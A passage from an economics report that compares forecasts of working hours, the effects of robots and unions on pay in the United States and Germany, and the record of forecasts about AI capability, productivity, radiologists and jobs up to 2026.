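A forecaster in 1931 could have predicted working hours quite well by extending the trend. British hours had fallen by about 0.45 per cent a year between 1870 and 1929. At that rate, men's annual hours would have fallen from 2,500 in 1931 to about 1,740 in 2011, 5 per cent below the actual 1,840. A steady decline towards Keynes's fifteen-hour week would have brought them to about 980 in the same year.

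Boppart and Krusell find that yearly hours per person fell by about 0.46 per cent a year across 25 countries between 1870 and 1998. At that rate, the working week would take about 250 years to fall from 48 hours to fifteen. Boppart and Krusell conclude that Keynes was wildly wrong about the size of the fall but right about its direction. They attribute the trend to an income effect slightly stronger than the substitution effect.

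A later forecast that extended the trend has also been close so far. In 1995 Ausubel and Grübler expected the lifetime working hours of British men to fall from 88,000 in 1981 to about 70,000 in 2050. A steady decline would mean a fall of about 7,800 hours by 2011. Crafts's figures, which use a slightly different definition, show a fall of about 7,400.

This makes the slow response of hours to income the best explanation of most of Keynes's miss. Unequal gains, slower growth and the fixed forty-hour standard are rival explanations of a smaller part. If the American week had kept shrinking at its 1930–1970 rate, it would be between 29 and 30 hours in 2030. It seems likely to be about 38 or 39, so the halt after 1970 accounts for about nine hours of the gap. The other 14 or 15 hours would have remained without the halt. Institutions explain differences between countries better, such as the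 difference of nine hours a week between Germans and Americans. But even German hours, averaged over the year, are 70 per cent above Keynes's figure.

The response to income describes how long people worked, but it does not prove that they wanted to work so long. Most workers choose from the jobs that employers offer, and few employers offer a fifteen-hour week with a full career. Ausubel and Grübler point out that hours also fell in countries where governments controlled the labour market, so free choice between pay and leisure cannot be the whole explanation. A forecaster can predict working hours without settling how far workers chose them, because the trend has been steady under very different institutions.

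### Short weeks today

Yearly working hours changed little between 2015 and 2024. They fell by 5 per cent in Germany, 2 per cent in the United States and 1 per cent or less in Britain and France. The Brussels Times' *EU working hours decline in a decade of shorter weeks across sectors* (2026) gives the average working week in 2025 as 33.9 hours in Germany and 31.9 in the Netherlands, the shortest in the European Union. These weekly averages are higher than the yearly totals suggest because they leave out weeks of holiday.

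The best-known experiments with shorter hours have tested a four-day week on full pay. In a British trial in 2022, 61 employers with about 2,900 staff tried shorter hours for six months, and 56 decided to continue. Employers who expected the change to fail were unlikely to volunteer, so the trial shows that some firms can do it but not how many would. Some politicians want longer hours instead. Fortune (2025) reports that Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, told Germans they would have to work more and that a four-day week would not maintain the country's prosperity.

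Forecasts of short weeks continue. In 2023 Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, said the next generation would probably work three and a half days a week because of technology, which is 28 hours if a day is eight hours. Ausubel and Grübler's trend gives a 27-hour week by 2050, with 33 hours for men and 22 for women, so Dimon's figure is plausible even without AI, provided it takes a generation to arrive.

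Economists who model the effects of AI disagree on whether it will raise or lower working hours. The main version of *AI and the Two Margins of Work* assumes that a 1 per cent rise in consumption reduces the hours people want to work for employers by about 0.3 per cent if wages stay the same. The lottery studies support this assumption. If wages also rose by 1 per cent, hours in the model would instead rise by about 0.2 per cent, because each hour of work would pay more. Boppart and Krusell need a stronger income effect than this to reproduce the long decline in hours.

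If AI made people 10 per cent richer through dividends or public payments and left wages unchanged, in this model they would work about 3 per cent less. If the same gain came as higher wages, they would work about 2 per cent more. A forecast of hours therefore needs a forecast of who receives the gains and in what form.

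## Whether the same technology paid workers differently under different institutions

If supply and demand alone decide who gains from a machine, it should affect pay in much the same way in places with similar markets, whatever their unions and laws. If bargaining power also matters, workers should do better where they have more of it. Economists have tested this by comparing countries, American states, factories and colleagues in the same firm. Differences between places are hard to attribute to unions because places with strong unions usually also differ in their industries, exports, taxes and schooling.

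### Industrial robots in the United States and Germany

An industrial robot works without an operator, and engineers can reprogram it for several manual jobs, such as welding or packing. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) measured how robots affected American commuting zones, areas within which people both live and work. They knew how many robots each industry had bought nationally but not where the robots were, so they estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. For example, if a tenth of an area's jobs are in an industry that adds 50 robots per thousand workers, and the other industries add none, the area's exposure is five robots per thousand.

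American firms might have bought robots because their industries were already in trouble, so Acemoglu and Restrepo looked at how quickly the same industries adopted robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States in using them. They found that between 1990 and 2007, employment and wages fell more in areas more exposed to robots.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applies the same method to 402 German local labour markets from 1994 to 2014. The table gives the local effect of one more robot per thousand workers.

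| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population in work | −0.39 points | +0.01 points |
| Average wages | −0.77% | −0.04% |
| Jobs gained or lost per robot | about −6 | about +0.3 |

The German effects are too small to distinguish from zero. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the countries, because the margin of error for the German employment effect runs only from about −0.05 to +0.07 points. The American losses are smaller for the country as a whole, at 0.2 points of employment and 0.42 per cent of wages, because people in other parts of the country benefit from cheaper goods.

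Each robot installed in Germany removed about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but about two new jobs appeared outside manufacturing, mostly in business services. *German Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, estimated the loss at roughly 275,000 manufacturing jobs, almost 23 per cent of the decline over those two decades. A forecaster who knew how many robots each country would install could have been right about factory jobs in both countries and still wrong about total employment in one.

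Dauth and colleagues also followed 720,562 people who worked in German manufacturing in 1994. Over the next 20 years, workers in heavily exposed industries spent 171 more days with their original employer than those in lightly exposed industries. They spent about two thirds of the extra time at the original plant in a different occupation, so firms were moving people to new work instead of dismissing them. Workers who stayed tended to earn more, while those who had to leave earned less. Machine operators in heavily exposed industries lost a total of about 41 per cent of one year's pay over the two decades. Most of the lost factory jobs were ones young people would otherwise have taken when they started work.

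German law makes dismissal expensive, which may be why existing workers kept their jobs. To check, Dauth and colleagues divided the regions by the share of workers who belonged to a union in 1993. Robots raised the number of workers who stayed at their original plant by twice as much in the more unionised regions, and manufacturing employment there fell only a third as much. But both differences are smaller than their standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance, and Dauth and colleagues do not treat them as proof that unions had an effect.

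Trade is a rival explanation. Germany exports many cars, and robots that make them cheaper can increase sales abroad and create work for suppliers. The growth in service jobs came only from robots in car production. Dauth and colleagues adjusted for each region's trade with China and eastern Europe, but that can't account for differences in trade between Germany and the United States as a whole. Trade is a weaker objection to the American result, because the industries that bought robots were not particularly the ones facing Chinese or Mexican imports. The areas exposed to robots were also not already on a different path between 1970 and 1990.

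German workers kept their jobs more often than American workers did, but they did not necessarily receive a larger share of the gains. Slides on an earlier version of the study, *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2018), reported that robots raised labour productivity but reduced wages and the labour share. The 2021 estimate for wages is close to zero, so neither version gives any sign that pay rose with output.

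### Works councils inside German plants

Comparing plants within one country avoids many of these problems. In German plants with at least five permanent staff, employees can elect a works council to represent them. The council can veto a dismissal, and only a labour court can overrule it. It has no right to negotiate wages, but it can influence which pay grade the employer assigns to a worker.

Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots*, studied 17,721 production workers in 718 plants, some of which installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They proceeded in three steps:

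1. They paired each worker in a plant that installed robots with a similar worker in a plant that did not. Both plants had a works council or both lacked one, and the two workers had similar pay, experience and occupations.
2. They compared how the two workers' careers diverged after the robots arrived.
3. They subtracted the divergence in plants without councils from the divergence in plants with them.

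After three years about 12 per cent of the workers had left their plants. The councils made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay when robots arrived. They had no effect on average wages. But workers in routine manual jobs, who competed most directly with the robots, earned about 3.5 per cent more than they would have without a council, because the councils prevented pay cuts. These results match the councils' legal powers, which are strong over dismissals and weak over pay.

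The councils protected jobs only where plants could replace workers easily. Where workers were scarce, plants without a council kept their staff just as often, because hiring replacements would have cost too much. A forecaster would therefore need to know both the law and the state of the local labour market.

Plants with councils may also have gained more from the robots. Their lead in output per worker over plants without councils grew from about 0.11 to 0.26 log points (about 30 per cent). Their lead in the share of staff in training grew from 5 percentage points before the robots arrived to 14.5 while they were arriving. But these are only comparisons between plants, and the lead in output may reflect better management, since larger and more productive plants are more likely to have a council. The results for jobs are more secure, since they hardly changed when Findeisen and colleagues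 allowed larger plants to follow a different trend.

The study covers production workers, so its findings may not apply well to AI in offices. Employers can introduce software without rebuilding a production line, so councils may have less time to negotiate retraining. The protection also disadvantaged outsiders, because plants with councils hired fewer new people when the robots arrived, although their total employment grew about as much as that of the other plants.

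American evidence on this cost is less favourable to unions. The economist Huetsch compared American local labour markets since 1980 and found that where the workers exposed to automation were more unionised, young workers lost more pay and employment relative to older ones, and overall employment fell faster. Huetsch's explanation is that unions make layoffs expensive, so firms that expect to automate stop hiring early. In Germany, the estimated loss for young entrants was smaller in the more unionised regions. The American results describe an association, and unions may have been strongest in industries that were declining anyway. Still, they are a reason not to assume that stronger unions always mean more jobs.

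### Who receives the profits from a patent

Workers can have bargaining power without unions or job protection laws. Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2019), in *Who Profits from Patents*, used tax records to compare small American firms whose first patent applications the patent office initially accepted with those whose first applications it initially rejected. These firms can hire and dismiss people with few legal restrictions, and the median one had 17 employees. The two groups had applied in the same year and technical field, and had been growing at similar rates.

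A valuable patent raised a firm's surplus (employees' pay plus profits before interest, tax and depreciation) by about $12,400 per employee a year. Pay rose by about $3,700 per employee, or 30 cents of each dollar of added surplus. Patents that looked worthless in advance had no detectable effect on pay, which suggests that the gains came from the patents and not from some other advantage of the firms whose applications were accepted.

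The average hides large differences between colleagues:

| Group | What happened to pay |
|---|---|
| All employees | About 30 cents of each extra dollar |
| Employees there when the firm applied | About 61 cents of each extra dollar |
| The same group without inventors | About 48 cents of each extra dollar |
| New recruits | No detectable change in starting pay |

The gains went mainly to men and to people in the better-paid half of the firm. Kline and colleagues think the firms paid experienced staff more because they were hard to replace. They estimate that replacing an experienced worker costs about as much as a new recruit earns in a year. New recruits, who were easier to replace, received the market wage.

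These findings are consistent with both views. Workers did share in the firm's success, as the bargaining formula implies, but their share depended on how easily the firm could replace them. The 30-cent figure may not apply to a machine that every firm can buy, because without a patent to keep competitors out, competition can pass most of the gain to customers.

### Unions and American inequality since the 1930s

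American income inequality fell as unions grew in the middle of the twentieth century and rose as they declined. The US census began asking regularly about union membership only in 1973, when unions were already shrinking. To cover the earlier years, Farber, Herbst and colleagues used more than 500 opinion polls and similar surveys from 1936 to 1986, with about 980,000 responses, in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (2021).

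Between the 1940s and the 1960s, union households were less educated than others and less likely to be white. They had 10 to 20 per cent more income than similar non-union households, and the difference was larger for the less educated. Unions therefore raised the incomes of people who would otherwise have been near the bottom of the income distribution.

Farber and colleagues estimated the effect of unions on inequality as the difference between actual inequality and inequality in an imaginary country without unions. To construct that country, they removed the union households and gave extra weight to similar non-union households, so that the population kept the same mix of education, age and race. If 40 of every 100 households of some type were in unions, each of the other 60 would count as 1.67 households.

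The growth of unions accounts for more of the fall in American inequality between 1936 and 1968 than their decline does of the rise between 1968 and 2014. Unions account for about 24 per cent of the fall in the Gini coefficient and about 10 per cent of its rise. For the gap between the top and bottom tenths of households, they account for 46 per cent of the fall and 16 per cent of the rise.

This method assumes that unions change only their members' incomes. Some non-union firms matched union pay, so the true effect could be larger. But unions could also have reduced pay elsewhere, if firms that paid union wages hired fewer people and more workers had to look for non-union jobs.

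Farber and colleagues also compared states in the same year, which comes closer to testing one technology under different institutions. All states had access to the same technology, so comparing them within each year removes any effect that technology had on every state equally. States whose union membership grew more, or fell less, had lower inequality and a higher labour share. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the supply of graduates and each state's mix of industries.

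Inequality might have weakened unions, or some third change might have affected both. To test whether unions reduced inequality, Farber and colleagues examined two policies that increased union membership. The Wagner Act, which Congress passed in 1935 and the Supreme Court upheld in 1937, gave workers the right to organise. During the Second World War, the National War Labor Board promoted unions in firms with defence contracts. States whose industries were more exposed to these policies gained more union members and became more equal. Defence production for the Korean War, when unions did not receive the same support, had no such effect.

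This is good evidence that unions reduced inequality in the 1930s and 1940s, but it doesn't prove that the loss of unions since the 1970s increased inequality by as much. Supply and demand also mattered. When Farber and colleagues added union membership to the usual equation for the college wage premium, a larger supply of graduates still reduced the premium by about as much as before.

### The minimum wage in the 1980s

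A minimum wage should affect the lowest-paid workers most, so its effects are easier to separate from those of a general change in demand for skill. DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992*, introduced the reweighting method that Farber and colleagues later used. They applied it to 1979-1988, when the federal minimum wage lost much of its buying power.

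In 1979 many workers, particularly women, earned exactly the legal minimum wage. A rise in demand for educated workers would not make wages bunch at that figure. DiNardo and colleagues estimated that the decline in the real minimum wage explains at most 40 to 65 per cent of the widening gap between middle and bottom wages. They concluded that institutions were as important as supply and demand in changing American wages over that period.

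The economist David Lee later compared regions where the national minimum was high relative to local pay with regions where it was low, and estimated that inequality would have fallen if the minimum had kept its value. By that estimate, policy caused the whole increase. The two results show how much the answer depends on method. With any method, it is hard to know what low-paid workers would have earned without a minimum, because the recession of the early 1980s and competition from imports also affected them.

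A fall in the minimum wage cannot explain much of the growth in inequality among well-paid people, because few of them earn close to the minimum. It therefore helps to explain the growth in inequality in the 1980s better than in later decades, when the highest incomes rose faster than the rest.

DiNardo and Lemieux (1997) compared the wages of American and Canadian men in 1981 and 1988 to check that these estimates do not apply only to the United States. The two economies are similar and trade heavily with each other, but their unions and minimum wages changed in different ways. They linked differences in how union membership changed to differences in how wages changed. This comparison is fairer than one between the United States and Germany, although Canada's supply of graduates and mix of industries also differed from those of the United States.

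### When technology weakens the union

These comparisons all treat institutions as separate from technology, which may be wrong. In *The Capitalist Machine* (2013), the sociologist Tali Kristal compared American industries from the late 1960s to 2007. Labour's share of income fell in construction, manufacturing and transport, where unions had been strong, and rose slightly in finance and services. Kristal argues that the decline of unions was the main cause, and that employers used computers in ways that helped weaken them.

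Kristal calls this "class-biased technological change", according to CEPR (2013), an American think tank. In this theory, computers help employers at the expense of most employees, not just graduates at the expense of other workers.

If Kristal is right, a study that credits unions with a higher labour share may be measuring an indirect effect of technology. Forecasters who knew how employers would use computers might then have foreseen part of the decline in unions and part of the resulting fall in pay.

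But Stansbury and Summers argued in their reply to Davis that technology cannot explain all of the decline. Union membership also rose in the 1930s and 1940s because the law changed, so changes in technology are not always what changes unions. In Germany, where works councils gave workers a say in how plants used robots, Findeisen and colleagues found no sign that the councils made plants less likely to buy them.

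### Labour shares and inequality across countries

If institutions were the main cause of changes in pay, countries with different institutions should have seen different changes since about 1980. In some respects they did. Robots reduced wages in the United States but hardly affected them in Germany, and inequality among men developed differently in the United States and Canada.

But the labour share fell in most of the countries in the OECD study described earlier, which included countries with strong unions as well as weak ones. It fell in Germany despite works councils, sectoral pay agreements and protection against dismissal. Böckler Impuls (2017), a magazine from a foundation linked to the German unions, reported the German robot researchers' conclusion that automation was an important reason.

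Institutions could still explain a trend shared by rich countries, because unions lost members in many of them over the same decades. The laws of one country, such as the American minimum wage, cannot explain it alone.

Economists also dispute how widely countries share the trend. Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton argue that the labour share has fallen mostly in the United States once statisticians treat housing and self-employment consistently. If so, differences in institutions could explain more than the usual figures suggest, though so could differences in competition or industry. Grossman and Oberfield, in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, also include trade with China and the changing make-up of the workforce among the proposed causes. Many of these changes happened together, so estimates of their separate effects may count the same decline more than once.

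### How much institutions explain

The share of American private-sector workers in unions fell by about 18 percentage points between 1973 and 2019. The table applies two estimates from Farber and colleagues to a fall of that size to give a rough range. It compares the results with the 0.144 rise in the Gini coefficient between 1968 and 2014 and the 5.2-point fall in the labour share between 1972 and 2016.

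| Basis of the estimate | Rise in the Gini coefficient | Part of the actual rise | Fall in the labour share | Part of the actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between states | 0.010 | 7% | 0.7 to 1.1 points | 14 to 20% |
| National changes over time | 0.03 | 20% | 7 to 8 points | More than all of it |

The periods and definitions do not match exactly, so these figures give only orders of magnitude. The comparison between states is probably too low, because it misses anything unions did for the whole country, such as campaigning for federal laws. The national comparison is probably too high, because it includes the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. Farber and colleagues regard it as an upper bound.

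The decline of unions plausibly explains between a tenth and a fifth of the rise in American income inequality since about 1970. The lower minimum wage adds to this, mainly in the 1980s and in the bottom half of the distribution, where it may account for about half of the change. Together they might explain a quarter to a third of the overall rise, though that total is a judgement, since no study here measures both over the whole period. Estimates of the effect on the labour share vary too widely to support a single figure.

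Institutions had a clearer effect on who kept their jobs than on wages. In the German plants, about 12 per cent of workers would typically leave within three years, and a works council reduced departures after robots arrived by 4 percentage points. But the councils did not change average wages, so they can't explain much of the difference between German and American wages after robots arrived. Most of that difference must come from other institutions, such as pay agreements that cover whole industries, or from market conditions such as German car exports. Comparing the two countries can't show how much each contributed.

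## How forecasts about AI have fared so far

There are enough forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) to check them at three of the steps between a technology and people's incomes: what the systems can do, how much more people produce with them, and what happens to jobs and pay. Most date from before 2025, and the outcomes are from 2025 and 2026. The evidence is uneven, because many capability forecasts come from organised tournaments, while the best-known forecasts about jobs are remarks by one person.

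### Capability

Early AI researchers expected too much too soon. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's chess forecast came true 29 years late, and Simon's forecast that machines could do any human work by 1985 failed. In the 2020s, forecasters instead expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest to predict AI systems' scores on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters' predictions were far too low, both in that contest and in a follow-up for 2023.

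According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus were the best calibrated. Superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments, were furthest off. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts did worse than the forecasters, so the ranking of the groups is less certain than the direction of the error.

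A larger test began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions have now been resolved. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
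|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In 2024 systems from Google DeepMind finished one point short of a gold medal at the olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, according to *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025). In July 2025 several AI systems reached the gold-medal standard.

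If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the same improvement in language models led to all four, so the record is closer to one large surprise than four separate ones.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So general pessimism about technology cannot explain the misses on AI.

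Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

AI systems have since gone beyond competition problems, and in 2026 they proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Anyone who put the chance of an AI winning an olympiad gold medal by 2025 at 2 or 9 per cent had little reason to expect research proofs a year later. That is an inference from their answers, not a scored forecast.

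### Productivity

Tests of productivity have shown forecasts erring in the other direction. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known experiment between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each one whether the programmer could use AI. METR also collected forecasts of the result, which the table converts into minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

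| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning researchers' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast before the trial | 76 |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

All three groups expected AI to save time, but it slowed the work down. The margin of error ran from 102 to 139 minutes, so the slowdown could have been slight, but even the low end was not close to any of the forecasts. The programmers did not notice the slowdown even after doing the work. Dubach regards this 39-point gap between belief and measurement as the trial's central result. However, the sample was small, and the programmers knew their own code very well, which left AI less to add. The result applies to the tools of early 2025.

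METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time AI appeared to save time. The returning programmers took about 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, with a margin of error from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new recruits took 4 per cent less time, and the margin of error again included the possibility of no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants admitted to holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI. Pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report how long each task took.

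Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand. With AI, four would take 40 minutes and six would take 95, so AI would save 27 per cent of the time. If the programmer keeps three of the four tasks where AI helps most out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 13 per cent. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason, but cannot say by how much.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, estimated a similar overall speed-up of 6 per cent, and 12 per cent on tasks where programmers had predicted a large benefit. The programmers' predictions were therefore somewhat informative about which tasks AI would help with, although they had been badly wrong about the average. The original forecast of a 24 per cent saving also lies within the later range for the returning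 programmers, so part of the 2025 error may have been in the timing.

Other evidence suggests large gains in some places. Epoch AI, a research institute, studied 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, made between April 2025 and June 2026. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of contributors' working days, the estimates for one person's changes added up to more than 24 hours. However, a project run by an AI company is not typical, and the time needed to reproduce code does not show how useful the code is.

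AI chatbots saved much less time in ordinary offices, at least at first, than in controlled experiments on single tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard found in *Large Language Models* (2025) that users in Denmark saved an average of 3 per cent of their time. A person who writes letters in half the time saves only 2.5 per cent of the day if letters take up a twentieth of it.

### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*.

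The ten years have now passed, and the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent. Employers had 7,469 vacancies in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives a lower 2025 average of $520,000, 48 per cent above the 2015 average. American consumer prices rose by roughly 36 per cent over those years, so the real increase was about 9 per cent. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025.

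The technical part of Hinton's forecast did much better. AI models have outperformed radiologists on benchmark tests since 2017, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of the Works in Progress article. But a model's accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points in a hospital that didn't supply its training data. American regulators have cleared more than 700 radiology models, though only 48 per cent of radiologists use AI at all.

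Even an AI that read images perfectly would not have done a radiologist's whole job. Radiologists spend 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They spend much of the rest talking to patients, teaching and doing administration, and some carry out procedures. Demand for scans grew as Americans aged and more of them got health insurance. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid also pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Market responses and institutions both kept radiologists in work, but their case cannot show which mattered more.

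In 2025 Hinton said that his 2016 remark was only about image analysis, and that radiologists would work with AI. Read that way, the remark was a technical forecast that came partly true. But his advice to stop training radiologists made sense only if hospitals would need fewer of them.

Jones (2026), who works on training programmes for the technologists who operate scanners, raises a different worry in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, that AI is taking over the routine work on which beginners learn. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 of these technologists, about 600 fewer than expected for a labour market of its size, but that shortage is not evidence that AI is keeping beginners out. Data on young workers in other occupations are more relevant to that question.

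### Young workers and the gap between novices and experts

Early experiments with chatbots suggested that AI would narrow gaps between workers. People with less expertise gained most from the tools, which helped them do what experienced colleagues could already do. If the labour market worked like the experiments, novices' pay and job prospects should have improved relative to experts'.

American payroll records show something else. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how far AI can do or speed up the tasks involved, and divided them into five equal groups. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10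 per cent in the other three. The shortfall is:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19, or 19 per cent

Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent overall.

The first version of the study, in August 2025, became known for a figure of 13 per cent, which rose to 16 per cent with two more months of data. Both figures came from a statistical model that allowed for events affecting whole firms. The latest figure is a plain comparison without a model. Measured that way, the shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it has grown by about four points in a year, not the six suggested by comparing the latest figure with the original 13 per cent.

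Firms made the change mostly by hiring fewer young people, with few dismissals. Employment fell mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it to assist their own work. Base pay hardly changed, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, some of it appeared before ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had already argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates were a poor explanation for a fall concentrated among beginners.

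The experiments and the payroll data may both be right, because they measure different things. Suppose a call centre employs ten novices who each handle two calls an hour and ten experts who each handle four, for 60 calls an hour in total. A chatbot raises the novices to three calls and leaves the experts at four, so the gap halves. If customers still make 60 calls an hour, the centre now needs only seven novices. An experiment that gives the tool to existing staff would measure the smaller gap but not the three lost jobs.

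Denmark's statistics office can link surveys of chatbot use to official pay records, which allows a direct check on the forecasts. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces and 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, accountancy and customer support. They compared changes in pay since the tools arrived between people who used chatbots and similar people who did not. By December 2024 the difference was close to zero, and the margin of error excluded any average effect larger than 2 per cent. The same held for hours worked, and for people who used chatbots every day.

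Chatbots had still changed work in these occupations. Most employers had introduced them in some form, and 85 per cent of users put the time they saved into other tasks. The earnings of users who moved to better-paid occupations grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers, but too few moved to change average earnings.

Young Danes in exposed occupations lost ground, as young Americans did, but the decline was no greater at firms that had adopted chatbots than at those that had not. This counts against the simplest account, in which a firm buys AI and stops recruiting juniors. AI could still be a cause, since firms may hire less before they adopt the tools, or may lose business to rivals that use them. The Danish records also end 18 months before the American ones, and the American gap widened in those months.

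### Warnings of mass job losses

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Nobody can call the forecast wrong until that period ends in 2030, and even then people could disagree about it because he said "could".

Only the early part of the forecast period can be checked so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no economy-wide displacement up to June 2026. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far but that AI might be replacing labour in some sectors, especially younger workers, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). In early December, new weekly claims for unemployment benefit were the lowest in decades, according to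 International Business Times. But claims count people who have lost jobs, so they would miss graduates who were never hired.

The decline so far has been much slower than Amodei warned. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 11 per cent in 43 months, a rate at which it would take about 21 years to halve. His forecast requires a sharp acceleration, which faster progress in AI might bring but which data to mid-2026 do not yet show. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that by 2026 Amodei was also arguing that AI might expand some kinds of work. Companies such as Snap and Block have blamed AI for thousands of redundancies, but a firm that hired too many people after the pandemic has reason to prefer that explanation.

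### The labour share in 2026

American employees' share of gross domestic income was 49.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and the year is on track to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929. Pay did not necessarily fall, but domestic profits before tax grew much faster, rising by 23.4 per cent in the third quarter, according to International Business Times.

AI seems to account for little of the long decline in labor's share of income. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports that the share fell from 66.2 per cent in late 1960 to 53.7 per cent in early 2026 on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' broader measure. It had mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, so roughly three quarters of the fall, and perhaps nearly all of it, happened before AI chatbots came into wide use. Small recent movements are hard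 to interpret because the Bureau revises its figures. Its first estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was 52.8 per cent, as reported in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, but it later gave 53.0 per cent, for the third quarter, as the record low.

The recent part of the fall also has other likely causes. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind it to a decade of ordinary automation, tighter hiring after the pandemic and capital spending (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). In the second quarter, output grew by 1.7 per cent while hours worked grew by only 0.3 per cent, and pay per worker roughly kept pace with prices or fell slightly behind.

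The employment gap for young workers is too small to change the labour share much. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations would normally earn 2 per cent of all pay. If a fifth of that pay disappeared and employers kept the money, the labour share would fall by about 0.2 percentage points. The Danish results give no reason to expect a large effect on everyone else's pay by the end of 2024.

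AI may also have lowered labour's share of income by raising the profits of the firms that sell it. Daco thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated gains further in a few companies. But much of the equipment comes from abroad, and what buyers pay for an imported machine is mostly income for foreign firms and workers. American net imports of the large computers used for AI reached a yearly rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, compared with about $50 billion a year up to 2023. No estimate separates these influences, so AI's part in the recent fall is a matter of judgement. It is probably small, and larger through profits than through lost jobs.

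### How the errors compare

Forecasters in the 2020s underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve, while the best-known economic forecasts overestimated how quickly AI would change output and employment.

| Step | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1958 | Chess champion within 10 years | 39 years | Too early |
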